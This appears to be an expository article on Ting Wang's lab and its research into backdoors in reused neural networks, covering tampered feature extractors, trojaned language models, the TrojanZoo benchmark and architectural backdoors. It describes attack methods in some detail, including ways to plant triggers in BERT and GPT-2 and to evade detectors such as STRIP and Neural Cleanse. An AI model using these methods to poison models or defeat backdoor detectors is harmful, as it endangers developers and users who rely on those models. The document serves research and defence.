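# Ting Wang's research on the security of reused machine learning models, and his students' part in it

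## The problem of reused models and the lab that studies it

Ting Wang is a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, where he leads the Algorithmic Learning, Privacy, and Security (ALPS) lab. Since 2017 he and his students have studied what can go wrong when developers build machine learning systems from parts made by strangers. Most of these parts are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, that a training process sets from example data. A developer who downloads a network can run and test it, but can't tell everything it will do from its parameters. Someone who alters a few parameters before the download can hide a behaviour that the developer then unknowingly builds into a product.

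### What a developer takes from a stranger

Suppose a small firm wants to sell an office door lock that recognises staff by their faces. It has a few hundred photographs of the staff, far too few to train a good neural network from scratch. So it downloads a pre-trained model, a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of faces, and adapts it.

*Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this sort as two functions, one feeding the other. The feature extractor (also called an encoder), written f, turns an input x, here the camera image, into a list of numbers v = f(x), the feature vector. The classifier, written g, uses that vector to pick one answer y = g(v) from a fixed set, such as an employee's name or "unknown". The lock's output is therefore g(f(x)). Most of the difficulty is in f, because the classifier is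 often a single layer of the network that the firm can train easily.

The firm next trains the downloaded model further on its own photographs, which developers call fine-tuning. It can adjust both f and g, or it can train only g, in which case the lock uses the stranger's parameters for f unchanged.

Developers accept all this because reusing a model saves time and computing power. Training a large image network took weeks on many graphics processors at the time, according to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), but a developer who started from someone else's parameters could often match the best results after a few hours on one. The early layers of an image network pick out edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any picture.

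To find out how common model reuse was, Ji and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, for machine learning projects that had been active in 2016. Of the 16,167 projects they found, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular image networks. An earlier paper from the lab, *Modular Learning Component Attacks* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2017), gave almost the same share, 13.8%, but from a pool of 27,123 projects and with two word-processing models added to the five. The counts for each image network are identical in the two papers, so the percentage depends a good deal on which projects one accepts as machine learning. The absolute number is more reliable, and it shows that a tampered copy of one of the five networks could have reached many projects.

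A dishonest publisher could alter f so that the lock mistakes anyone wearing a certain pair of yellow glasses for the office manager. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, the glasses are its trigger, and a model with a backdoor is a trojan model. A trigger can be a pattern that works on any input, like the glasses, or a specific input, such as a photograph of a particular person. The lab's early papers used specific inputs as triggers.

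Two figures measure how well the trick works. If intruders in yellow glasses try the lock 100 times and it mistakes them for the manager 97 times, the attack success rate is 97%. If it correctly classifies 990 of 1,000 people without the glasses, its clean accuracy is 99%. The attacker needs both to be high. Clean accuracy matters because the firm will test the lock before selling it and throw out a model that does badly. But nobody in the firm's test photographs wears the glasses, so the firm can't learn from a good score whether the model has a backdoor.

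### Backdoors before the lab's 2018 paper

Wang's group did not invent the backdoor. Gu and colleagues posted *BadNets* in August 2017, and its subtitle already referred to the "Machine Learning Model Supply Chain", the route by which data, designs and trained models pass from their makers to the people who deploy them. They poisoned the training data by adding mislabeled images that carried a trigger, then trained the network on the mixture. One of their networks, which read American street signs, mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point.

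They also tested reuse by retraining the American network to read Swedish signs. The retrained network did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. So a backdoor could survive retraining for a new task, but with a weaker effect. The trigger made the new system unreliable rather than making it give an answer the attacker had chosen.

Other researchers developed related ideas within months. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, considered a vendor who sells a network with a hidden function. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors through the training data. One of their motivating cases was face recognition for payment apps.

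In all of these cases the attacker controls the training or at least some of its data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement. The attacker downloads a finished model, alters it and republishes it, without ever seeing the original data. He first chooses a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of the image. He then picks a neuron inside the network that responds to that region and adjusts the colours of the logo until the neuron fires strongly. To replace the missing training data, he builds a substitute image for each person the network can recognise, starting from an average face and changing its pixels until the network classifies it as that person with high confidence. Each substitute goes into the training set twice, once plain with its proper label and once with the logo and the label of the person to impersonate.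 Finally, he retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron.

In slides for a February 2018 talk, Liu and colleagues report that this attack on a public face recognition network succeeded on 95.5% of images from the original data and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.6 percentage points. The work took three to four days on a laptop without a graphics processor. They attribute an earlier attack of this kind, through contaminated training, to a 2013 article by Geigel.

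Wang, Ji and Zhang released their preprint on modular components in August 2017, the same month as *BadNets*. They published a conference paper, *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, later that year. Both of their papers use the phrase "for the first time", which is too strong for backdoors in general but fairer for the narrower case they had in mind, where the attacker supplies one component and does not know what the developer will build around it.

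The conference paper tested that case on a copy of a skin cancer screening system, with 3,239 public images of skin lesions. The attacker wanted one patient's malignant lesion to be classified as benign. Since he did not have the developer's classifier g, he trained a simple stand-in. He then scored every parameter of f on how far a small change would push the chosen image towards the wrong diagnosis, and on how much it would affect the results for other images. He altered only the parameters with a high first score and a low second score.

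The researchers report a 95% success rate after changing 4.27% of the parameters, none by more than 0.001, when the developer trained only the classifier. When the developer fine-tuned the whole system, changes of that size worked about half the time, and the attacker had to make them ten times larger to reach 100%. The attacker also needed at least a fifth of the developer's own training data in these tests.

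The 2018 paper by Ji and colleagues described an attack that no longer required the developer's data. They called the threat a model-reuse attack, in which a tampered pre-trained model harms the system whose developer adopts it. They distinguished it from *BadNets* and from Liu's trojaning attack because the tampered model is only one part of the system, the attacker neither knows nor controls the other parts or the fine-tuning, and the attacker does not have to add anything to the inputs.

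### Wang and his students

Wang earned his first degree at Zhejiang University in China and his doctorate at Georgia Tech. He was at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania when he wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers, and then became an associate professor in Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology. Stony Brook University's *Ting Wang* page now lists him as associate professor and Empire Innovation Scholar in computer science. Li, whose CV names Wang as adviser throughout, was at Penn State until May 2023 and at Stony Brook from that August, which helps to date Wang's move.

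Five students matter most for the work on reused models. Yujie Ji, first author of the 2017 conference paper and the 2018 paper, worked on tampered feature extractors. Xinyang Zhang coauthored both papers and later turned to language models; dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Zhang's *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* under 2021. Ren Pang, a doctoral student at Penn State from 2019 to 2023, studied the security of automated model design and, according to Pang's résumé, owns the code of TrojanZoo, the lab's shared platform for testing attacks and defences. All three have gone to Amazon, according to the ALPS Lab page.

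Zhaohan Xi extended the study of backdoors to graphs, which are data made of linked items, and to systems that reason over stores of linked facts. Xi finished a doctorate at Penn State in 2024 and is an assistant professor at Binghamton University. Changjiang Li has focused on backdoors in encoders that learn from unlabelled data, and has moved to the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Yujie Ji is easy to confuse with Shouling Ji of Zhejiang University, whose name also appears repeatedly in the author lists. Shouling Ji is a long-standing collaborator of Wang's, not a student, and supervised Li's master's degree before Li joined the lab.

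### The grant and its plan

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Wang a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, for a project titled *Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models*. According to Penn State's *CAREER* record, it ran from 15 August 2019 to 31 December 2023. NSF data show $98,551 for a first part at Lehigh, with a budget that ended in December 2019, and $199,713 for the part at Penn State, so the grant moved with him.

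The project description is also the plainest statement of Wang's public position. It attributes the danger to "a lack of standardization, regulation, and verification" of third-party models, and the project's long-term aim is "more principled practices" in building and running machine learning systems. Wang had used nearly the same words since 2017. He and his coauthors compared the reuse of models with ordinary software development, where flaws such as Heartbleed, in a widely shared encryption library, had taught developers that a borrowed component can endanger everything built on it.

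In their 2017 conference paper, Ji, Zhang and Wang suggested that reputable publishers digitally sign their models, so that developers could confirm that a file was genuine. They saw two obstacles. Models can be gigabytes in size, which makes signing and checking them slow, and converting a model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes it slightly, so a genuine copy no longer matches its signature. A publisher might therefore have to sign a separate version for each platform. A signature doesn't help with models from unknown sources, because it proves only who made the file. For these, they suggested looking for images to which the model f gives a very different feature vector from those of similar images, since such an image may lie close to a trigger. This can work only if the developer's data resemble the data the system will process in use.

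The grant turned these suggestions into a programme with four aims:

- to find out, by experiment and by analysis, under what conditions model-reuse attacks work and what patterns they leave;
- to build a chain of tools that detect a backdoor, identify its trigger and repair the model;
- to develop one theory for tampered models and tampered inputs, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects;
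- to put all of it into a testbed where others could try out attacks and defences.

By 2022 the tool chain was more clearly defined. In *CAREER*, a poster for a June 2022 meeting of NSF grant holders, Wang (2022) called the idea "lifelong security" and assigned a check to each stage of a system's life. When a developer acquires a model, a tool inspects it. After the developer combines it with other parts and fine-tunes it, a second check validates the assembled system. Once the system is running, a monitor audits it as inputs arrive. If any of these checks finds a backdoor, a repair step tries to make the model "unlearn" it.

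The door lock shows why one check would not be enough. When the firm downloads f, it has no classifier yet whose answers it could examine. After fine-tuning, it can test the whole lock, but only on photographs it owns. The yellow glasses may first appear on an intruder at the door, and by then only the monitor can catch them. Wang also proposed using several defences together because attackers might know the defences and adapt to them. The poster presents a design, without measurements of how well the checks work together.

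## Attacks carried by reused models, 2018 to 2021

Ji and colleagues first cited their GitHub count to motivate their 2018 attack. VGG, a family of image networks, accounted for 931 of the 2,220 projects that reused a popular model. A developer may choose a tampered copy when first building a product, often from several near-identical variants (VGG comes with 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers), or install one later as an update. Retraining the whole system takes time, so the developer will be tempted to swap in the updated file without examining it closely.

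### An attack without the developer's data

The attacker in the 2018 paper has a genuine copy of f with its original classifier, one trigger input that he wants the system to get wrong, and one reference input from the class he wants it to choose. For the door lock, the trigger could be a photograph of an accomplice, and the reference could be a picture of the office manager from a social media page. He doesn't have the developer's data, and he knows nothing about the classifier g or the fine-tuning, or even how many classes the finished system will have.

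He starts by making noisy copies of both photographs. For each pixel he decides how much to replace with random noise, adding as much as possible while the original network still recognises the picture. The copies keep the parts that matter for recognition and differ everywhere else.

Next he runs the copies through f and looks for features that stay stable. Each feature i gets a saliency score

s_i = μ_i / σ_i,

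where μ_i is the feature's mean across the copies and σ_i its deviation. A feature with a mean of 6 and a deviation of 0.5 scores 12, while one with the same mean and a deviation of 3 scores only 2. The attacker keeps the features with the largest scores, because a classifier that gives all the copies the same answer presumably relies on them. In the speech tests, different inputs had largely separate sets of such features, which helps to explain how he can move one input without disturbing the rest.

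Finally he changes f itself, choosing parameters by two scores, as in the lab's 2017 attack. Here the first score is how far a small change to a parameter would push the accomplice's stable features towards the manager's, and the second is how much it would disturb the manager's own features. He has no other photographs to check for side effects, so he uses the manager's as a proxy for everyone else's. In the setting that worked best, he changes only parameters in the top 5% of a layer on the first score and the bottom 5% on the second. If the two scores were unrelated, about one parameter in 400 would qualify. He repeats the last two steps until the accomplice's features stop moving or no parameter qualifies, then publishes the model.

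### Four test systems

Ji and colleagues tried this on four systems. For each trial they picked an input that the genuine system classified correctly and that was not in the fine-tuning data. They tampered with f to target it, then built and fine-tuned the whole system as a developer would. These are their results for the three classification systems, at the best setting:

| System | Developer's data | Attack success rate | Average confidence in the wrong answer | Loss of clean accuracy |
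|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 3,239 images | 98% | 0.865 | 0.3 points |
| Speech recognition (spoken digits) | 4,684 recordings | 96% | 0.943 | 0.6 points |
| Face verification | 25,000 images | 97% | 0.903 | 0.3 points |

In the skin cancer case, a developer would have little evidence of tampering. He fine-tunes on four fifths of the 3,239 images and tests on the remaining 648 or so. The genuine system gets 77.2% right, about 500 images. A loss of 0.3 points is about two images. Retraining the same genuine model can shift the score by that much, because training starts from random values. A developer who downloaded only the tampered file also has nothing to compare it with.

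When the researchers allowed changes only to the top 1% of parameters, the attack's success rate fell to 76%, because too few parameters qualified. With a much looser rule, the success rate was 80% and the accuracy loss grew to 1.2 points. A single model could hold ten triggers at once. All ten worked in 90% of trials, and the accuracy loss was again 1.2 points.

Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate on the skin images settled at around 96% after some 400 passes through the data. The speech tests suggest a reason. Changing the middle layers of f worked best for the attacker. Changes to the last layers can be small, but fine-tuning easily undoes them, and changes to the early layers have to be large, which lowers accuracy. When a developer left f alone and trained only g, the attack succeeded every time and the system's accuracy was 12 points lower.

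The steering system combined three networks, one for each of three cameras behind a car's windscreen. When the researchers tampered with only the centre camera's network, the squared steering error was 0.22 on trigger scenes, against a normal mean of 0.018. Because the error is squared, this twelvefold difference means the typical error in the angle itself was about three and a half times the normal one. When they tampered with the two side networks instead, the error was still 0.18, even though the trigger image never passed through a tampered network. They attributed this to the similarity between the cameras' views of the same scene. The error reached 0.67 when they tampered with all three networks and used all three images as triggers. The attacker can therefore make the car steer badly at a chosen scene, but the tests do not show that he can choose the angle.

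A larger gap in the face results is that Ji and colleagues did not test new photographs of the same person. They report success rates of up to 100% on noisy copies of the triggers, but they counted only copies of triggers that had already worked, and the copies were computer-made variations of one file. A door camera takes a new picture each time, in different light and from a different angle, so the 97% figure does not measure how often the accomplice would get in.

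### Why the attack works and why it is hard to stop

The paper's main explanation for the attack's success is that a network with millions of parameters has spare capacity, so it can memorise one odd case without changing its behaviour elsewhere. To test this, the researchers removed a quarter and then half of the filters (small pattern detectors) from the face network and retrained it. Going from the half-size network to the full one raised attack success by 28% and the system's accuracy by 13.3%. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the smaller networks were also worse at recognising faces and the researchers tested only three sizes of one network. The loss of accuracy does show that shrinking the model is a poor defence.

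They also argued that the attacker can ignore g because most classifiers are simple enough to be nearly linear. If f shifts the accomplice's features towards the manager's, the classifier's output shifts roughly in proportion, whatever its exact parameters. They didn't measure this, but their tests with other classifiers give it some indirect support. On the skin images, success was 99% with one more simple layer in g but 80% with a convolutional layer, a more complex kind. In the speech system the convolutional layer made less difference, with success still at 91%. About 73% of the tampered skin cancer models worked with every alternative design.

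The lab had already named file size and number formats as obstacles to digital signatures. Size looks like the smaller obstacle, because an ordinary computer can compute a checksum in seconds for the largest single network in the 2018 tests, which has 145 million parameters, or about 580 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. Number formats are a more serious problem. Changing the parameters by about 0.0001 is enough for an attack, so a checker can't accept a file that is merely close to the original.

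According to Ji and colleagues, most reusable models came from untrusted publishers, so a signature would not help. The developer would instead have to find the small region where f behaves oddly, in a space far too large to search. Ordinary software security tools don't help much either. One standard method traces which parts of a program a suspicious input can influence, but in a neural network the input may influence every part.

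The researchers tried one simple countermeasure, adding random noise to every parameter of the downloaded model. With noise of 0.5% of the average parameter size, the attack still worked 94% of the time, and the system's accuracy fell by 2.3 points. With noise of 2.5%, the attack worked 88% of the time, and accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

Nor does a genuine model remove every risk of reuse. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, worked out which public model a developer had started from and used that knowledge to fool the finished system, without tampering with anything. (The first author is Bolun Wang, not Ting Wang.)

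All these networks are small by today's standards. The three classification systems had between 17 and 145 million parameters, and the largest steering system had 325 million, while large language models now have hundreds of billions. If spare capacity is the right explanation, bigger models should be easier to tamper with, but the 2018 experiments can't confirm that.

### Triggers made of words

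*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the threat to text. The conference version, with Xinyang Zhang as first author, appeared in September 2021. A language model learns from huge collections of text which words go together. Developers reuse it much as they reuse an image network, with the language model as f and a small task-specific model as g.

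A common word makes a poor trigger because it appears often in ordinary text and would set off the backdoor when the attacker doesn't want it to. Earlier attacks on text avoided this by using rare strings such as "cf", but these look out of place. Zhang and colleagues used combinations of ordinary words, so that the backdoor responds only if, say, "Alice" and "Bob" both appear. A separate text generator then wrote a sentence that contained the words and fit the surrounding passage.

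The combination works only if training also includes harmless examples that contain just one of the two words. Adding them raised a tampered XLNet model's accuracy on comments with a single trigger word from 20–36% to 98–99%.

The trigger also works in any passage, whereas the 2018 attack targeted particular inputs. But unlike the 2018 attack, this one requires some data for the task, such as 2.5% of the developer's data or a similar dataset from elsewhere.

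The team tested three language models: BERT, XLNet and GPT-2. Using Wikipedia comments, they tried to make BERT and XLNet mistake abusive comments for harmless ones or the reverse. This worked in 86% to 99% of cases, and full fine-tuning lowered the rate by at most 4.4 points. The systems still classified ordinary comments almost as well as genuine systems did.

In question answering, the system had to find the answer to a question in a given paragraph, and the attacker wanted it to pick an answer from the inserted sentence. The system did so in 79% to 97% of cases. On clean paragraphs, the share of exactly correct answers fell by less than one percentage point.

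In the third task, GPT-2 continued text, and the attacker wanted it to produce insults. If the developer did not update GPT-2's own parameters, 94% to 97% of the continuations after a trigger were toxic. Full fine-tuning reduced this to between 74% and 80%, so it helped more here than with the comments. After ordinary prompts, at most about 4% of the continuations were toxic.

Attacks prepared with substitute data had mixed results. Those prepared on abusive tweets still succeeded on Wikipedia comments about 90% of the time or more. Those prepared on questions about news articles succeeded on the Wikipedia-based questions at least 96% of the time, but the model's share of exact answers on clean paragraphs dropped from about 80% to below 60%. The paper counts this as a successful transfer, but even a basic test would show a developer that something was wrong with the model.

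Zhang and colleagues also paid online workers to judge the generated sentences. On a scale of 1 to 5, the generated sentences averaged 3.84 for fluency, and real sentences from the web averaged 3.77. The raters may not have been very discerning, since they also found that the generated sentences fit their context better than the original sentences did. At least one of the paper's examples is ungrammatical, saying that in a solar eclipse "a massive of frozen light falls over the forest".

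The inserted sentence changed people's answers in 16% of the toxicity cases and 21% of the question-answering cases. Some of the measured success may therefore come from a change in the text's meaning rather than from the backdoor.

The researchers adapted two defences from image recognition. One of them, STRIP, mixes a suspicious input with a clean one and checks whether the system's confidence in its answer stays unusually high, as it would if a trigger dominated the mixture. When they set STRIP to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean comments, it caught between 6% and 71% of the comments with triggers in natural sentences, depending on the model and the type of trigger. On BERT, it caught 66% to 95% when the attacker had scattered the trigger words through the text. But natural sentences did not always hide a trigger better. On XLNet, STRIP caught them more often than the scattered words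 in four of six comparisons.

Neural Cleanse checks a model before use by searching for a small change that would push every input into one class. In the comment task, the researchers counted a success if a real trigger word was among its top 20 candidates. It succeeded on 25% to 44% of the tampered BERT models and 13% to 38% of the XLNet ones. Both defences were built for images, so these results don't measure how well a method designed for text would do.

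### What other researchers did with the two papers

Zhang's language model attack is the clearest case of direct use. In 2022, Cui, Yuan and colleagues released OpenBackdoor in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. The toolkit has working versions of 5 defences and 12 attacks, including Zhang's. They compared his attack with five others on BERT models that judge whether a movie review is positive, and it succeeded 97% of the time. When they planted the backdoor using short reviews and then fine-tuned the model on a larger, clean set of long ones, Zhang's attack still worked 93% of the time, while the other five fell to between 11% and 77%. When they used long reviews first and then short ones, its success rate dropped to 70%, the lowest of the six.

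Cui and colleagues also measured whether a text kept its meaning after the trigger was added. Zhang's attack scored 7 out of 100, and the next lowest scored 50. Cui and colleagues warned that attacks with such low scores may succeed partly because the meaning changed, a problem Zhang's human raters had hinted at. Zhang's triggers did score well for fluency on the toolkit's automatic measures, which supports the original claim that they read smoothly.

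The evidence on the 2018 paper is mostly citations. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes the model-reuse attack and notes that it seems to work only on a limited set of inputs, whereas an ordinary backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) at the University of Chicago soon overcame that limit in *Regula Sub-rosa*. They planted a trigger that works on any image and stays dormant until a developer adds the targeted person or object as a class. They tied the trigger to the features of an inner layer, which developers usually leave unchanged. With a few phone photographs of American stop signs, they reached 100% success on a traffic sign system. But success fell to zero if the developer fine-tuned any layer before the tampered one. Ji and colleagues had described a very similar problem a year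 earlier, but the Chicago preprint does not cite them, so it is better seen as parallel work than as a sign of the lab's influence. Zhang's paper later drew on both.

The language model paper is also missing from at least one recent account of the field. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces text backdoors from trigger words to triggers based on style and sentence structure, and then to attacks on models that generate text. Its examples of attacks on these models date from 2024, four years after Zhang's team made GPT-2 produce insults in response to a trigger.

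## A common test platform and the risks of automated model design, 2020 to 2023

Early backdoor attacks chose the trigger before modifying the model. In Liu's trojaning attack, for example, the attacker adjusts a logo to excite a chosen neuron, then retrains the network. But retraining can change which neurons the logo excites, so the trigger may no longer suit the finished model. Ren Pang's work on backdoors began with this mismatch and led to a shared test platform, then to a study of automatically designed networks.

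### Designing the trigger and the model together

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Shouling Ji and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the CCS security conference in 2020, compared two ways of fooling a network. An attacker can adjust an input's pixels slightly until an unmodified network gives a wrong answer, or leave the input alone and change the model, as in the lab's 2018 attack. A backdoor with a trigger pattern changes both the input and the model.

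Each method has a price. Changing the input makes the picture look less like the original, and changing the model causes mistakes on other inputs. The attacker therefore tries to minimise

ℓ(x; θ) + λ ℓ_f(x) + ν ℓ_s(θ),

where x is the altered input and θ stands for the model's parameters. The first term measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer, the second how much the input has changed, and the third how much the model's other answers have suffered. The weights λ and ν express how much the attacker cares about each price. The procedure alternates between the two unknowns. It improves x while the model stays fixed, then retrains the model on ordinary data mixed with copies of x. In the experiments it usually settled in fewer than 20 rounds.

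The researchers expressed the input change as a fraction of the change needed when the attacker alters only the input, and the damage to other inputs as a fraction of the damage done when he alters only the model. On German traffic signs, 5% of the full input change cut the damage to other inputs by almost half. On skin images, they held both measures at a fifth of the full amount. Changing only the input then gave an average confidence in the wrong answer of about 0.25, changing only the model gave about 0.4, and changing both gave more than 0.8.

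Their explanation is geometric. A network divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each answer. To change the answer for an image by altering the model, the attacker has to push a region's boundary outwards until the region contains the image, which also changes the answer for any other image inside the bulge. If the attacker first moves the image a little towards the boundary, the bulge can be shallower. Because images have many dimensions, the bulge's volume shrinks much faster than its height. Pang and colleagues proved that moving the image always reduces the bulge's volume by a larger proportion than it reduces the image's distance from the original boundary, assuming two classes, a flat boundary before the attack and a spherical bulge.

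This served the grant's aim of one theory for tampered models and tampered inputs, since a single formula covered both and the proof showed why they reinforce each other. But the proof applies to something much simpler than a real network, so most of the support for the theory comes from the experiments.

The method also made existing attacks stronger. It raised the success rate of Liu's attack on traffic signs by 39 percentage points, with a trigger of the same size and transparency. The researchers then optimised the attack against Neural Cleanse and STRIP at once, and both defences did much worse against it than against the original. A combined detector, which used Neural Cleanse's estimate of the trigger to help STRIP, improved detection only slightly. This suggests that Wang's plan to protect systems by layering several defences may not work well.

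### One platform for attacks and defences

By 2020 it was hard to say which attack or defence was best. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *TrojanZoo* that researchers had tested Liu's attack and the Chicago group's latent backdoor with different triggers, data and networks, so nobody could compare the results. Most papers tested a new defence against only a few attacks and tended to assume that the attacker would not react to the defence.

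TrojanZoo is open-source software that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions. The version in the 2022 conference paper covers image classification and contains 8 attacks, 14 defences and 16 performance measures. The attacks include *BadNets*, Liu's attack, the latent backdoor and the lab's joint method from *A Tale of Evil Twins*. The defences fall into four groups: some clean up each input, some flag suspicious inputs, some repair the model and some inspect it for a backdoor. The measures include attack success rate, clean accuracy, running time and how closely a trigger recovered by a defence matches the real one.

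The shared platform also made it easy to test common choices in attack design. Most attacks used a small square as the trigger, but when the researchers scattered its nine pixels at random, the success rate of *BadNets* rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. The joint method succeeded 99.7% of the time with a single-pixel trigger.

### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

The platform gave a clearer answer to a question that matters to anyone who reuses a model. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes:

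| Attack | No fine-tuning | Classifier only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| Liu's trojaning attack | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
| Reflection backdoor | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
| Latent backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Joint method (Evil Twins) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% |

Training only a new classifier had almost no effect on the attacks. Fine-tuning the whole model greatly weakened three of them but had little effect on the latent backdoor, whose designers had planned for fine-tuning.

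In this test the developer's task used the same dataset as the original model. The attacks' ranking reversed when Pang and colleagues moved models from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, to CIFAR10. *BadNets* still worked 77% of the time, while the joint method fell to 14.3% and the latent backdoor to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The researchers suggest that the attacks that were stronger in the first test fit their training data too closely. Developers usually reuse a model for a new task, so the second test is closer to practice, and it makes the latent backdoor look much less dangerous.

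The lab's 2018 attack had also survived fine-tuning. The TrojanZoo results neither confirm nor contradict this. That attack is not among the eight, and because it targets particular images, fine-tuning may affect it differently.

### What the defences cost

The most thorough defence on the platform was adversarial retraining, in which the developer trains the model on deliberately misleading inputs until it classifies them correctly. It cut the success rate of seven attacks to about 10%, again the level of guessing, and that of the eighth to zero. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs from 95% to about 84%. An office door lock retrained this way might misidentify 11 more people in every 100, too many for most firms to sell it.

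Fine-Pruning, a gentler defense, removes neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate and then fine-tunes the rest of the model. It lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and nearly eliminated several attacks, but the latent backdoor and the joint method still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Detectors do not lower clean accuracy, but their results depended heavily on the attack. When set to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean images, STRIP caught 7% of images with a *BadNets* trigger, hardly better than chance, and 99% of those with a trigger from the lab's joint method. The joint method's triggers still dominate a blended image, which is the sign STRIP uses to detect a trigger. An attacker who knows this can train the model to ignore very faint triggers. When the researchers did this with a larger trigger, STRIP's detection rate fell by more than 85 percentage points.

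### TrojanZoo among other benchmarks

TrojAI, a contest sponsored by the US government, supplied more than 10,000 trojan models for images and text, and entrants had to pick them out without knowing which attacks the organisers had used. That is a fairer test of a detector than one run by its inventors. But a contest with fixed, secret attacks can't easily show why a detector fails or how an attacker would respond to it. TrojanZoo was built to study those questions.

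In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) write that TrojanZoo and another benchmark, BackdoorBench, both concentrate on backdoors hidden in training data or parameters. They call TrojanZoo "widely used" for checking detectors but name no users in that passage, which limits its value as evidence of direct use. They also describe TrojanZoo as a collection of ready-made models that includes transformers, the type of network behind language models. But the 2022 paper describes a tool for producing and testing backdoors, and its experiments use only older kinds of image network.

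The TrojanZoo code page is firmer evidence that the software is available. TrojanZoo installs with one command and requires PyTorch 2.0 or later, which was released in 2023, so its maintainers kept working on it after the paper came out. The page also hosts the Evil Twins code.

### Why automatically designed networks are easier to attack

Pang next turned from a network's parameters to its layout, meaning the operations it contains and the connections between them. Neural architecture search automates the choice of layout. Most popular methods design a small block, called a cell, from a set of possible operations and repeat it to form the network.

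Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared networks from 10 search methods with 7 designed by hand. They trained all of them in the same way on three image datasets. The searched networks were often more accurate, scoring between 96.7% and 97.2% on CIFAR10, against 95.1% to 96.8% for the others. They were also easier to attack in most of the tests:

- **Misleading inputs:** On CIFAR10, small pixel changes moved an image to its second most likely class more than 90% of the time, and to its least likely class more than 75% of the time. More than 300 of 1,000 images fooled seven searched networks. Fewer than 10 fooled as many hand-made ones.
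- **Bad training data:** When 20% of the labels in CIFAR100, a version with 100 classes, were wrong, the searched networks lost about 4 points more accuracy.
- **Backdoors:** Liu's attack succeeded almost every time on most of the searched networks for CIFAR10, with less than 3 points' loss of clean accuracy.
- **Copying and privacy:** An attacker could more easily imitate a searched network by sending it questions, or work out whether a particular image had been in its training data.

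The gap narrowed as the researchers allowed larger pixel changes, because every network then failed. On the hardest dataset, the hand-made networks leaked more about their training data than the automatically designed ones.

The proposed explanation is that automated search favours layouts that learn fast at the start. Training every candidate fully would take too long, so a search judges candidates early. DARTS, a well-known method, approximates full training with a single step. In networks that learn fast early on, the error changes smoothly as the parameters change, and different training examples push the parameters in similar directions. The researchers measured how much these directions varied between examples before training and found that the variation was more than 100 times smaller in the searched networks.

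Attackers benefit from the same properties. They find misleading inputs by following the slope of the error, as training does, and this works better when the slope is smooth and consistent. A network that fits its data easily will also fit wrong labels easily.

One of the ten methods picks layouts at random from the menu. In the backdoor and privacy tests, its networks did not share the others' pattern, which suggests that the preference for networks that learn quickly matters more than the menu. This is still a correlation, since the researchers did not change a network's smoothness while keeping everything else the same.

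They tried to correct two common features of searched layouts. The cells tend to be wide and shallow, and they contain many skip connections, which pass data forward unchanged. Deeper cells with fewer skip connections made DARTS networks harder to attack. Misleading inputs succeeded 65.6% of the time in the harder case, down from 86.7%, and backdoor attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time, down from 99.9%. But searching for deeper cells takes longer, and wrong labels harmed the new networks more. Adversarial training after the search helped some of the networks much more than others.

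### A weakness in the layout itself

If ordinary searches find vulnerable layouts by accident, an attacker could look for them on purpose. Pang, Li and colleagues developed such an attack, called EVAS, in *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2023. The attacker publishes only a layout. The developer trains it from scratch on clean data, so there are no tampered parameters or poisoned images to find. The attacker then uses a second network, a trigger generator, to compute a different alteration for each image.

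The attacker's difficulty is finding a suitable layout. The researchers' menu had five operations for each of six connections, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possibilities, and training a network and a generator for each would be slow. EVAS instead estimates how easily a generator could learn to fool a network with random parameters. It computes how the network's output responds to small changes in the generator's parameters, and collects the results in a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. The score is

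κ = λ_max / λ_min,

the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest eigenvalue. A low κ means that training can make progress at a similar speed in every direction, so the generator should learn quickly. In a test on 900 random layouts, those with a low κ had high attack success rates, while κ said little about clean accuracy. The search repeatedly takes a good layout, swaps one operation and replaces the oldest layout in its pool.

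These are the attack success rates for the layout it found, an ordinary hand-made network called ResNet18 and two random layouts:

| Dataset | EVAS | ResNet18 | Random I | Random II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 81.5% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR100 | 61.0% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet16 (120 classes) | 55.8% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 32.2% |

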